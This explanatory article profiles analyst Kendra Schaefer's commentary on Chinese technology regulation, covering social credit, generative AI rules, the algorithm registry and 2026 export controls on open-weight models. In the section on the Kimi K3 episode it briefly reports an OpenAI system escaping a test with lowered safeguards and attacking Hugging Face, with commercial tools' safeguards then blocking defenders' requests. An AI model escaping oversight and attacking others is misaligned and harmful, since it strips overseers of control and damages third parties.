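# Kendra Schaefer on Chinese technology regulation, AI rules and chip controls: ChinaTalk and the wider podcast record

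## Kendra Schaefer, ChinaTalk and what the record shows

Kendra Schaefer is an analyst of Chinese technology policy and a partner at Trivium China, a consultancy that tracks and forecasts Chinese government policy. Trivium works for multinational companies and institutional investors from offices in Washington, London, Shanghai and Beijing, according to the Sinica Podcast's *Introducing the Trivium China Podcast* (2025). Schaefer runs its technology research. She briefs investors, companies and governments on Chinese tech regulation and the state's data projects, and edits Tech Blips, a daily policy brief, according to two speaker profiles taken together, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Kendra Schaefer* and the Hinrich Foundation's *Kendra Schaefer*.

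Schaefer came to policy from web development. She told Georgetown University's podcast *U.S.-China Nexus* that she moved to China at 19, studied Mandarin in Beijing, and opened a small web studio just as foreign companies were arriving. When the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites, began causing problems in the mid-2000s, clients wanted to know what the rules were, so she started reading Chinese regulations. In her arguments, she still tends to start from an official document and then move on to what a company has to build or hand over to comply with it.

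### ChinaTalk and the search for an episode

ChinaTalk is a podcast and newsletter on China, technology and US-China relations. Jordan Schneider started it in 2017 as ChinaEconTalk, modeled on Russ Roberts's economics podcast EconTalk. ChinaTalk now describes itself as a hybrid of think tank and media outlet. Schneider earned a master's degree in economics at Peking University and worked for the hedge fund Bridgewater and the research firm Rhodium Group. Lawfare's *Jordan Schneider* also lists the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and the Chinese video company Kwai among his former employers.

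The show is aimed at policymakers. ChinaTalk's *How Will China Shape Our Future?* claims an audience from the White House to the boardrooms of the largest US companies. That is advertising copy, but the guest list partly supports it. Senator Mark Warner discussed AI regulation on the show in May 2023, and Nicholas Burns gave an interview in January 2025 while he was US ambassador in Beijing.

A search of ChinaTalk's own pages and feed, Lawfare's episode pages and several podcast directories found no episode with Schaefer as a guest. This does not rule out an appearance, because the search covered only part of a catalogue that Play Podcasts puts at 525 episodes, and several of the lists give titles without guests. ChinaTalk's feed covered April 2018 to March 2019 and late 2020 to May 2021, and Lawfare's pages covered spring and autumn 2021. Among the directories, Play Podcasts' *ChinaTalk*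 listing covered September 2017 to January 2020 and September 2022 to June 2023, Podm8 covered April to July 2021, LanguaTalk covered parts of 2021 and 2022, and My Podcast Data's *ChinaTalk (Jordan Schneider)* had a selection from 2017 to 2025.

Two of Schaefer's colleagues, Trivium co-founders Andrew Polk and Trey McArver, have appeared on ChinaTalk. Polk discussed the Communist Party's 19th Congress with Schneider in September 2017, and returned with McArver in January 2019 for *Chinese policymaking made easy*, on the size of the bureaucracy and how it forms policy. Schneider interviewed other specialists on Schaefer's own subjects. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, discussed commercial credit scores in 2018. Samm Sacks covered data law in 2018 and again in 2023, when Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also came on to compare AI regulation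 in China, the United States and Europe. Schaefer's traceable interviews are on other programmes.

### The agencies and the terms

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, writes and enforces many of the rules on online content, data and AI. It comes up in nearly everything Schaefer says about domestic regulation. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers China's export controls, which limit the sale or transfer of listed goods, software or technology abroad. The United States has its own controls, including some on advanced chips. Schaefer has discussed recent US technology controls on her firm's podcast, according to the episode list in Trivium China's *China explores its key points of trade leverage* (2025).

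An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are public. Officials designed export controls around identifiable sellers and buyers, so the controls are hard to apply to a model whose copies can spread to any country.

### Social credit: a file, mostly without a score

In 2019 Schaefer discussed China's social credit system on *China Tech Talk*, a podcast of the news site TechNode. TechNode introduced the system as widely misunderstood outside China and summarised her account as a broad framework for better regulation and enforcement that applies to companies and government agencies as well as individuals. The popular view abroad was instead that each citizen has a single score, which falls when they misbehave or criticise the leadership.

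She explained the reasoning behind her account at length in the Georgetown University interview. The episode is undated but probably dates from 2024, because she describes the CAC, which took its settled form in 2014, as ten years old. She said she had lived in China for some twenty years and had never heard anyone there mention a social credit score, so she and her colleagues spent about a year studying the government's documents. There were thousands, all public, which ruled out the idea that the system was a secret project.

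The earliest treatise they found dates from 1999. China was preparing to join the World Trade Organization, its markets were full of fraud, and its courts were too weak to police companies that dumped waste or cheated customers. The treatise proposed using data to fill the gap, and Schaefer called the resulting system "a plugin to the legal system". The environmental regulator had records of fines, the tax bureau of unpaid taxes, and the courts of lost lawsuits, but they did not share them. Combining these records would let any regulator see whether a company habitually broke the law. The state could then apply rewards and penalties until the company complied.

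Individuals were added later, for a fairly mundane reason. Companies consist of people, so a regulator thought the state should also keep files on the people who run them. The files hold compliance records that government departments already had. The Ministry of Education, for example, contributes cases of exam cheating and falsified academic papers, but not ordinary grades.

Schaefer traced the score to certain city governments, which took the shared records, added local data and rewarded residents who had clean files and did something for the community, such as donating blood. Rewards included free city bikes or a free audio guide at the museum. Residents with low scores went without these perks, but she said the scoring itself carried no penalty. Many cities never had such a scheme, and no national law created one. She also set out to correct the false story that street cameras feed the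 system by catching people who spit on the pavement.

She still thought the system could do harm, because bringing records from separate offices together lets the state learn much more about a person, whatever officials currently do with them. In her hypothetical example, an AI tool predicts from a man's file that he is likely to default on child support, and a judge in an unrelated case gives him a higher fine because of it. She saw no evidence that this was happening, but thought it could.

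Her correction is well grounded on what the system collects and which laws set it up, which documents can settle. Documents are weaker evidence of how a local official uses a file, and she described the practice as messy, fragmented and often ineffective. She also said that the state does not see social credit as a mechanism of social control, "although there's an argument to be made there". There surely is, because a scheme that presses people until they comply controls them in some sense. A narrower version of her point still holds, that the pressure aims at compliance with existing law and works through a shared file more than through a number.

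### Digital sovereignty

Schaefer told Georgetown University that social credit is not connected to how the Chinese state governs the internet. She explained internet governance through digital sovereignty, the idea that a state has the right to control the internet within its own borders. Western critics object that Beijing uses the idea to justify censorship and surveillance, and that it breaks a global network into national pieces. Schaefer called both criticisms valid, but she asked her host, Eleanor Albert, to set censorship aside and consider whether governments may make rules for what happens online in their own territory. She said they already do, and that the European Union's rules differ from those of the United States. She expects the differences to grow over fifty or a hundred years and some fragmentation to follow.

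Setting censorship aside is a useful exercise, but it works better for Europe than for China. Schaefer says the CAC grew out of the propaganda department and that its early policies treated the internet much like a digital newspaper. The same agency later took on data security, so censorship is harder to separate from other regulation in China's institutions than it is in an argument.

She described three ideas beneath the Chinese rules. One is that the internet is not a place beyond the law: a person who may not print a newspaper offline may not publish news online either. From this follows the second, a ban on anonymity, since the state cannot hold people to account if it does not know who they are. Opening an account generally requires a mobile number, and the number leads back to an identity document. (People still get around this, she added; the internet is full of holes.)

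Schaefer's third idea concerns the belief that China has no notion of privacy. She said people in the West expect the law to protect their data from governments, hackers and marketers. In the Chinese version, the law still protects against hackers and marketers, but the government is the citizen's partner in that protection. "The government gets a pass", she said, but it imposes privacy rules on everyone else. This explains how a state with extensive surveillance can also write a strict data protection law for companies. It also leaves citizens with little protection from the most powerful holder of data, which Schaefer did not deny. She called the wider habit of putting the group above the individual extremely problematic in practice, especially since the state decides what counts as harm to the group.

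In Schaefer's simplified description, the state makes the platforms responsible for most enforcement. She had once imagined, as many foreigners do, a million censors in a windowless office reading posts all day. The platforms verify users' identities, hire moderators and build automatic filters. Some banned keywords come from the CAC, and the platforms choose others on the spot. When a scandal breaks that the state wants gone, the platforms add the related text and images to their filters, and the CAC disciplines any platform that removes too little. Because most people use the same few services, the state gets a great deal of reach through a small number of companies.

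The state can also apply pressure through internet service providers, because anyone who opens a website needs a licence number from them. It later extended licensing to blockchain networks and, through the algorithm registry, to AI tools.

The CAC shares this work with other agencies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which Schaefer described as a body of engineers, oversees hardware and networks. The National Data Bureau, new in 2023, is responsible for developing data as an economic resource. Schaefer said the CAC had struggled to write good data security rules but had learned a lot in ten years, and that she knew of no regulator anywhere that was handling data flows well.

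### Didi and data that crosses borders

The Didi affair had brought the data question to foreign investors' attention three years earlier. Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York in the summer of 2021, and within days the government cracked down on it for misusing customer data. China Focus' *Didi and China's Data Regulation* (2021) reported one speculative explanation, that an American listing might expose sensitive data to American counterparts, but noted the difficulty that Didi was far from the first Chinese technology company to list in the United States.

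Schaefer discussed the case that year on *China Tech Investor*, another TechNode podcast, with hosts Elliott Zaagman and James Hull. TechNode's summary emphasised that Didi had gone ahead with the listing against Beijing's wishes and that waves of regulatory punishment followed. TechNode also promised listeners help with the new rules for China's tech firms in general. The programme framed the affair as more than one company's privacy lapse, but the summary attributes no specific argument to Schaefer, so it cannot show how she weighed data security against disobedience.

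Schaefer discussed cross-border data more generally in the Georgetown University interview. Officials had issued guidelines on sending data abroad that they apparently thought were specific, but companies found them impossible to follow and resorted to guessing. After foreign firms complained, the state published clearer guidance, only weeks before the interview. Companies told Trivium that it was an improvement but still not very clear. In Schaefer's telling, the state often does not know what it wants from companies, and this confusion is a large part of what businesses have to deal with.

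She also expected Beijing to compromise on digital trade, even as it rejected any criticism of censorship at home. Her reason was that the Chinese scholars who helped prepare the Personal Information Protection Law had studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation closely. They wanted a law that met domestic needs without being so unusual that it cut China out of global data flows.

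Schaefer doubted that China wants to spread its model abroad. She disputed the argument that going easier on Chinese technology would one day let Beijing impose censorship on everyone else. From what she could tell, Beijing mostly wanted other countries to leave it alone. She offered less evidence for this judgement about intentions than for her account of social credit, where she could point to the documents. She saw China's approach to AI the same way. Governments had begun to negotiate international rules, and she said China was "petrified of getting left out" and used sovereignty to argue that nobody could exclude it over what it did at home. She did not accept that this put Beijing beyond criticism, but she still wanted China in the talks because it was already home to some of the world's largest AI companies.

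## China's generative AI rules and the algorithm registry

China had begun regulating AI at home well before those talks. Its third set of AI rules in about two years covered generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, and the rules were still in draft when Schaefer first appeared on the Sinica Podcast that May. Host Kaiser Kuo paired her with Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center who had translated the draft for his website, China Law Translate.

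### How the draft grew out of earlier rules

In The China Project's transcript *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, Schaefer starts with the earlier rules because she thinks they show that Chinese regulators focus more on what an algorithm does than on the product it is part of. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms covered shopping sites and video feeds, but also the software that schedules delivery riders, since it too turns a constant stream of user data into recommendations. One worry at the time was that if a rider ran red lights and finished a trip in 15 minutes, the algorithm would set the same time for the next rider.

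Rules on "deep synthesis", roughly AI-made or AI-edited media, followed in January 2023. Officials had deepfakes in mind, but they defined the term broadly enough to include chatbots, so Schaefer thought ChatGPT clearly fell under it already. Daum saw hardly any difference between deep synthesis and generative AI as the CAC defined them, and was surprised by an update so soon. Schaefer thought the update's new element was training data, which the deep synthesis rules had left out.

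She attributed the pace to one-party rule. Chinese regulators "like to fail fast and often", she said, issuing a broad rule, seeing what goes wrong and revising it without having to argue it all again. Daum agreed but warned against reading too much into any single rule. He called the draft a band-aid and told listeners not to confuse it with long-term plans such as the national data market.

Under the draft rules, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Translation*, anyone offering a generative service to the public would be responsible for its output as the producer. The output would have to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and be true and accurate. Before launch, the provider would have to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm. It would also have to collect users' real identities and label generated images and video.

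Daum distinguished a visible label, which warns readers, from a technical mark, which lets officials trace content to the tool that made it. Schaefer tied the technical mark to the ban on anonymity. The ban already covered even smart cars, and officials now wanted to extend it to machine-made content. She doubted that visible labels would be much use on chatbot answers, since a user can copy the text without the label.

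### The training-data clause

Schaefer worried most about a clause requiring developers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. In her deliberately simplified account, OpenAI had trained its model on the internet, which is full of inaccurate and biased text. A Chinese developer who took the clause literally could not do that. No one had defined the terms or decided who would judge whether data met them.

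Daum also found the clause unworkable. He pointed out that unicorns do not exist, but a faithful reproduction of a unicorn painting is accurate data. He thought the neighbouring clauses were nearly as bad. The draft barred training data that infringed copyright, although it was unsettled whether training on copyrighted work infringes copyright at all. The consent rule for personal information also left it unclear what a developer should do about a stranger in the background of a street photograph.

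Schaefer expected companies to tell the CAC that the clause would put them out of business, and thought comparing the draft with the final text would show where they had complained. In the meantime, she expected companies to use generative AI mostly for narrow corporate purposes, depending on the final version. A carmaker, for example, owns its customer data, has a specific purpose for it and can show both to a regulator. Kuo noted that Rogier Creemers of Leiden University had argued much the same in DigiChina's specialist forum *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* But Kuo thought it absurd to build an enormous neural network for a few narrow tasks, and Schaefer conceded the point.

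Daum, playing devil's advocate, expected AI content to keep spreading on Chinese social media because people want it and the state would struggle to keep out foreign or illegitimate tools. He said officials enforce content rules mainly when something causes a disturbance, so much else would get through, though the threat of punishment would make people cautious. He and Schaefer disagreed less than it sounds, because she was asking what a company could lawfully build and he was discussing what people would do anyway.

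### What the final rules changed

The CAC and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is noticeably softer than the draft:

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Public services only |
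| Training data | Developers must be able to ensure its accuracy and objectivity | Providers must take effective measures to increase them |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Assessment and filing | All services offered to the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Retraining or similar measures within three months | Prompt removal, correction and a report to the authorities |
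| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Warnings, correction orders or suspension; other penalties only under existing laws |

Schaefer's first prediction was largely right. The clause she had singled out now required an effort rather than a guaranteed result. Comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime appear to have prompted several of the changes, according to Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The final text did not resolve Daum's copyright objection. It still forbids infringement without settling whether training infringes, and it keeps the consent rule. But Daum did see a clear change of priorities. Dawn's *China's new rules on AI-generated content* (2023) quotes him as writing that many of the strictest controls now yielded to promoting the industry.

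Her prediction about narrow corporate uses is harder to judge, since she had made it conditional on the final text. Sun and Zeng report that eleven companies had clearance to offer generative services to the public by 4 September 2023, so the rules did not confine the technology to corporate use. But the measures did not cover tools that a company used only internally, so enterprise use was less regulated.

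### Who must register, and what they file

The filing duty in the final measures relies on the algorithm registry, which the CAC created under the recommendation rules and amended under the deep synthesis rules. The registry later became a cornerstone of Chinese AI regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In November 2024, ChinaTalk published a detailed account of the filing procedure, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous author Bit Wise. It draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process.

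The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". In practice this means chatbots and image generators open to the public, though industry insiders told Bit Wise that the duty could also cover products meant only for businesses.

A company normally begins with the ordinary algorithm registration. The recommendation rules give it ten working days after launch to report its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the information it intends to publish. The deadline falls after launch, which suggests that officials wanted to be notified of services rather than to approve them. Bit Wise's sources described this step as largely a formality, and it is the only step for many products.

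For public generative services, the authorities added a much harder procedure that Chinese lawyers call the large-model registration. The company submits a security self-assessment, a service agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial cyberspace office accounts to test the model before launch. If officials object to the model's behavior, the company adjusts it and they test again, sometimes over several rounds. The sources all expected content control to be central, but they disagreed about whether the company or the CAC starts the process, and whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the paperwork.

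Scholars have disagreed over whether this amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argued that officials treated it more like a licence, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. On Bit Wise's evidence, Sheehan is right about the large-model procedure, while the ordinary procedure is closer to registration. Schaefer had grouped the registry with China's other internet licences in the Georgetown interview, which fits the large-model procedure much better than the ordinary one.

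By August 2024 the CAC had listed 190 successful filings. It does not publish failures, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, only adjust its model and try again. Some companies could keep retrying for a long time without appearing in the data.

### What Schaefer counted

Early in 2025, the Chinese startup DeepSeek surprised foreign observers with a language model that matched leading Western ones. Schaefer thought the registry, as a public list of China's AI tools, could help explain where DeepSeek came from. For Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, she put all the CAC's records on generative tools up to April 2025 into one spreadsheet. She presented the results that June in Sinica Podcast's *Seeking the Next DeepSeek* (2025).

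Schaefer counted 3,739 "generative algorithmic tools", of which 3,234 were deep synthesis records and 505 came from the newer system for generative AI services. The label covers anything from DeepSeek's model to a program that makes product pictures for online merchants. The records contain 2,353 company names, which she rounded down to about 2,000 companies to allow for subsidiaries. Roughly 250 to 300 new tools were being added each month.

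The CAC's records also separate tools that a company offers to other developers from consumer apps built on such tools. Schaefer treated developer tools as a rough sign of serious development, and counting only those left 1,104 tools from about 650 companies. The filter is useful but coarse, because it also includes companies that sell access to a slightly altered copy of someone else's model. She suspected that most of the 971 tools whose records included the term "large model" were such copies.

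To sort the tools by sector, she had DeepSeek assign each one a single category and then checked a sample of 500. General-purpose and multimedia tools together made up 2,053 records, more than half the total, followed by education with 222 and healthcare with 203. Her explanation was that big Chinese companies would rather rebuild the basic technology than depend on a rival for it. The registry is not much of a test of her 2023 prediction of narrow corporate tools, because it leaves out the internal tools she had in mind, though the registered tools look very different from what she predicted.

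### Duplicates and denominators

Schaefer's total may include several hundred duplicates, though she allowed for only "a few duplicates". Bit Wise found that companies usually complete the ordinary registration before the large-model one. If that is right, many of the 505 newer records describe models that are also among the 3,234 older ones. Schaefer's own study lists PengCheng Mind, a model from a state-backed laboratory, under two registration numbers in different formats.

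Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) gave a lower official figure than 505 for the end of March. The other 159 are probably apps that run on a model filed by someone else. Local offices register these apps separately. Figures from MLex (2026) imply that there were 105 such apps at the end of 2024 and 435 a year later, so 159 in the spring would be about right.

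Schaefer linked about 834 of the 3,739 registered tools, or 22%, to the state. Most of the registered tools had gone through only the easier procedure, so calling this the state's share of AI licences would be misleading. She defined state ties broadly, including state-owned companies and research labs as well as private firms in which a state fund held a small stake, but counted Huawei and ByteDance as private. She found the ties through batch searches of official databases and warned of errors.

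She gave more weight to what the state bodies were building. State-owned companies often relied on technology firms. PetroChina, for example, developed its oil and gas model with help from China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek. State research labs were more original. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates alone had at least 30 tools.

Foreign companies account for 0.5% of the same total, with 19 records from 13 multinationals. Only Canva, the Australian design company, had registered a tool for other businesses to build on. The rest were adding AI to products they already sold, such as IKEA's shopping assistant. Schaefer attributed the low share to technical and regulatory barriers in China and geopolitical risk in the companies' home countries. That is plausible, but a list of successful registrations cannot show which of these factors kept other companies out.

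*China's AI Landscape*, a later ChinaTalk article by Zilan Qian, extends the analysis to more than 6,000 records, up to November 2025. Qian credits Trivium's reporting as the inspiration and uses some of its data, so Schaefer's research reached ChinaTalk, though not through an interview. Company totals depend heavily on which records are counted. Schaefer credited China Mobile with 41 tools and China Telecom with 38, while Qian, using only the newer system for this comparison, found three models for China Mobile and five for China Telecom.

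Qian also describes the limits of both datasets. A new version of a model usually gets no new entry, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models appear as one. Military work, internal corporate systems and overseas services are missing. Entries typically appear two to five months after filing. Some of the growth may also reflect subsidies, because local governments pay for entries. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

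These gaps matter for Schaefer's boldest conclusion, that DeepSeek was "more of an inevitability than an anomaly". The records show a crowded field, but DeepSeek had three registrations and Alibaba 66, and Schaefer herself pointed out that the number of registrations is a poor guide to how innovative a company is. Her better argument, which doesn't depend on the registry, was that fierce competition among Chinese internet platforms had already produced TikTok, Temu and Shein, each of which caught foreigners off guard. That is a good reason to expect more strong Chinese models.

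### How filing has changed since

The Interim Measures were still the basis for filing in late 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) now publishes figures for two routes, described in its 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Generative services file nationally, while an app that simply calls a model already on file registers with the local office. Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. One of Bit Wise's lawyers had said that the CAC could not keep up with filings and was thinking of sorting models by risk. The local route should ease the load, but it sorts apps by whether their model is already on file rather than directly by risk.

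Enforcement has also tightened, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes partly to the labelling of AI content. Schaefer had thought labelling would be hard to enforce. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that in November Apple gave developers a page for submitting declarations about generative AI apps in mainland China.

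By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245 nationally filed services and 955 locally registered apps. New national filings outnumbered new local registrations by 446 to 330 in 2025, but local registrations outnumbered national filings by 224 to 133 in September and October 2026. Schaefer wrote in 2025 that competition would move from basic models to applications, and that the registry should show this. The new figures fit that prediction, although some of the nationally filed services are themselves narrow applications.

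## Open models, export controls and Beijing's 2026 rules

The filing rules apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. They do not determine whether a company may post the weights (trained parameters) of its best model for anyone in the world to download. By the summer of 2026, Beijing was reportedly treating that as a matter of export control. Schaefer discussed it on the Trivium China Podcast with the host, her colleague Andrew Polk, who mostly drew out her arguments without challenging them.

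### The Kimi K3 episode

The July episode came shortly after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Polk said K3 was much closer to the leading American models than many people had thought possible, though Schaefer still considered Chinese models relatively far behind.

The Financial Times had just reported that MOFCOM was leading talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI lab Zhipu about tighter export controls. According to Polk's account of the report, officials were considering limits on sending model weights and training data abroad, and had discussed stopping foreign factories from making chips designed by Chinese companies. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, had already reported on 8 July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent.

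Schaefer said on the episode that nobody outside knew what MOFCOM would do, but that Beijing was clearly trying to balance three aims.

The first is competitive models. For about 15 years, China has hoped to build a set of technologies that people abroad would choose over American ones, and cheap open models are its best chance so far. She thought a permanent ban on exporting them would throw away "the most momentum China has ever gained".

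Security is the second aim. A company can withdraw a closed model as soon as someone finds a dangerous flaw, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Attackers could use a Chinese model to attack China's own infrastructure, or another country that would then hold Beijing responsible.

The third, controllability, was her term for the state's power to decide which technology leaves the country. She traced this concern to Manus, a startup whose AI agent attracted wide attention in 2025. Rong Zhihui recounts in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer, and that Meta agreed in December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and the state's investment reviewers prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Schaefer said the deal showed regulators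 that China now made technology worth keeping and that they lacked good tools to keep it.

She also told a story in which the first two aims conflict. An OpenAI system had escaped a test in which its safeguards were lowered and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on leading commercial tools blocked its requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 instead. Customers want a model that no supplier can restrict, which helps Chinese companies sell theirs. But such a model will probably help attackers as well as defenders.

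### Xi's speech

Schaefer read aloud parts of Xi Jinping's 17 July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi's first proposal was to encourage open source and sharing, and his second was to keep AI safe and controllable. Schaefer noted that such lists are often in order of priority and concluded that China had no intention of retreating from open source. She also expected far more domestic regulation, and probably an attempt to control the pace of model releases.

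In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) was more cautious. He compared Xi's pairing with an older formula in which development and security depend on each other, and noted that the 2023 generative AI measures give the two equal emphasis. He thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. His reading seems safer, since Schaefer's argument that openness comes first depends partly on the order of a list.

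The speech is also weak evidence for her third aim, keeping Chinese technology in China. In the passages she read out, "controllable" meant that AI should stay under human control. The Manus case is much better evidence for that aim.

### How MOFCOM could hold back weights

On the July episode, Schaefer offered what she called a guess. She said that when two interests collide in technology policy, Beijing almost always looks for a way to serve both. Here, it could let foreigners use a new model online immediately but delay the release of its weights until the model had passed a strict security assessment or received some kind of licence.

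MOFCOM's leading role suggested two lists it might use. The first was its control list for dual-use items, goods with both civilian and military uses, which already covers rare earths. Exporters of listed items must apply for a licence. Nobody had used that list for anything like model weights, and Schaefer wondered whether posting a file online even counted as an export. The second was the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which MOFCOM runs with the Ministry of Science and Technology. China had used it to prevent an unapproved transfer of TikTok's technology. Either list would let officials control releases model by model, which Schaefer called "a terrible pathway" because so much could go wrong.

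Schaefer was most confident that there would be delays. MOFCOM had been slow to license rare earths even when the buyer, the seller and the leadership all wanted the sale. The CAC's approvals for sending data abroad had been stuck for two and a half years. A similar delay would do much more harm in a market that changes every two months.

The data approvals also showed the problem with requiring officials to approve only "safe" exports without defining safe. Officials stopped approving them because nobody wanted to be responsible for letting through a major risk. MOFCOM had no expertise in AI safety and would have to rely on someone else's tests, in a field where experts still disagree about what to test for. She also feared that Beijing could persuade itself to guard its technology too closely, or that one serious attack could frighten both governments into restricting everything. She still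 thought reasonable safeguards were "desperately needed".

Near the end, Schaefer conceded that the whole argument might seem irrelevant within two years. Most companies may soon pick a model that is good enough and keep it, so a six-month wait for new weights would hardly matter to them. She compared this to the race to build 5G networks, which had dominated discussion for a long time. When she recently asked a college class who had heard of it, no one raised a hand.

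### The American side

Chinese labs faced pressure from Washington too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies over mass distillation, the large-scale training of one model on another's outputs. On the July episode, Schaefer interpreted this as the US government looking for a reason to act against Chinese models and trying out intellectual property theft as a justification. She saw "a lot of angst" but no real strategy.

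She said Washington was using a method that had worked against weaker rivals. In 2024 it banned software from Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, and no other Russian product took its place. China has a deep technology industry, so banning one product does not stop the next. Others had argued that Washington did not need to ban the models, only to make them seem risky enough that large companies would avoid them. She doubted this would work while demand was strong and there were few American alternatives.

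The Kaspersky comparison is a good argument against expecting much from a single ban. Her account of Bessent's motive is weaker, because she did not discuss whether the distillation had happened or how much it had helped. If it was extensive, Washington would have a real grievance, whatever its other motives. The threat remained an issue in the autumn, when Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported the commerce ministry's objection.

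### The plan of 21 August

On 21 August the CAC issued an action plan for 2026 to 2030, which was the subject of that month's episode of the Trivium China Podcast. Polk introduced the plan as a regulation, but Schaefer described no new penalties in it. It covers "cyberspace enterprises", a category that includes AI labs, social media platforms, online shops, cybersecurity firms and small software companies. Schaefer had not seen the state group AI companies with the others in this way before.

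Schaefer found much of the plan's guidance for companies familiar. Under the plan, companies should spend more on basic research, join national science projects and help factories and farms adopt digital tools. Regulators will keep working on personal data, monopolies, hidden platform fees and contracts that force merchants to sell on only one platform.

The newer part concerns business abroad. Beijing intends to use bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the BRICS group to make it easier for Chinese firms to operate abroad. It will also warn them of foreign trade restrictions, set up centres that advise on foreign law, and build a database of overseas legal disputes. In one short line, Beijing also says it will regulate how these companies compete overseas. Schaefer found this line very interesting because regulators had rarely called in a Chinese company over a foreign complaint,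 but she admitted she was "going on four words".

Her example of the problem was AliExpress, which the European Union had fined €550 million for failing to prevent sales of illegal goods. European officials assumed that Chinese platforms did not care about the law, but in Schaefer's deliberately simplified account, the platforms were partly behaving as they would at home, where a company can promise a regulator improvement several times before it has to deliver. She thought the fines were probably justified and that Beijing knew it.

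This is why she thought Beijing would be blamed whatever it did. If it leaves the companies alone, their violations give China a bad name. If it teaches them foreign law, she expected critics to conclude that it was helping them "abuse foreign legal environments better". Even real improvement might earn little credit. She gave the example of counterfeiting, which had fallen a great deal in China over twenty years with little thanks from abroad. Her prediction about foreign opinion is hard to test so early, but she also made the useful point that having fewer unsafe toys on the market is good whatever anyone thinks of Beijing's motives.

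Polk mentioned a related draft from the same day, which would have companies report to China's planning agency throughout the process of investing overseas, partly to stop technology from leaving as it had with Manus.

### The October draft

MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposed on 16 October, would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biopharmaceuticals. Fourteen would be prohibited from export and 26 would be restricted, meaning their export would need a licence. The prohibited group would include AI that writes and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted.

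Rong explains that a large model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions: training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. A model is also restricted if it was trained on what the state classes as "important data", and one trained on "core data" may not leave the country at all, whatever its size.

The ministry explained how the rules would work in a set of answers to journalists, MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). For a model in the restricted group, the treatment depends on how it goes abroad:

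| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Use through a website, app or programming interface | Not an export of model technology |
| Lightweight version running on a user's device | Not an export of model technology |
| Technology already public through open source or papers | Exempt |
| New open-source release | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
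| Other installation abroad | Export, normally needing a licence |

The open-source exemption covers only technology that is already public. A new release needs a licence, which MOFCOM says will come almost as soon as the company files. In Rong's reading, the open version of Kimi K3 qualifies for the exemption despite having more than 2 trillion parameters, because its weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the size threshold, but it cannot use the exemption because it is closed.

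### How her July analysis held up

Schaefer was right about the tool MOFCOM would use, which was the second of the two lists she had named. MOFCOM also answered her question about whether posting weights is an export by offering a licence for open-source releases. She was also right that officials would distinguish online access to a model from possession of it.

MOFCOM's draft proposes an automatic licence instead of the strict assessment Schaefer had imagined before any weights were released, so it avoids the lag she described, at least on paper. It also avoids the problem of defining safe AI, because it measures size, computing power and world rank instead of danger. Those are easier to check, but a model can enter or leave the top ten without changing.

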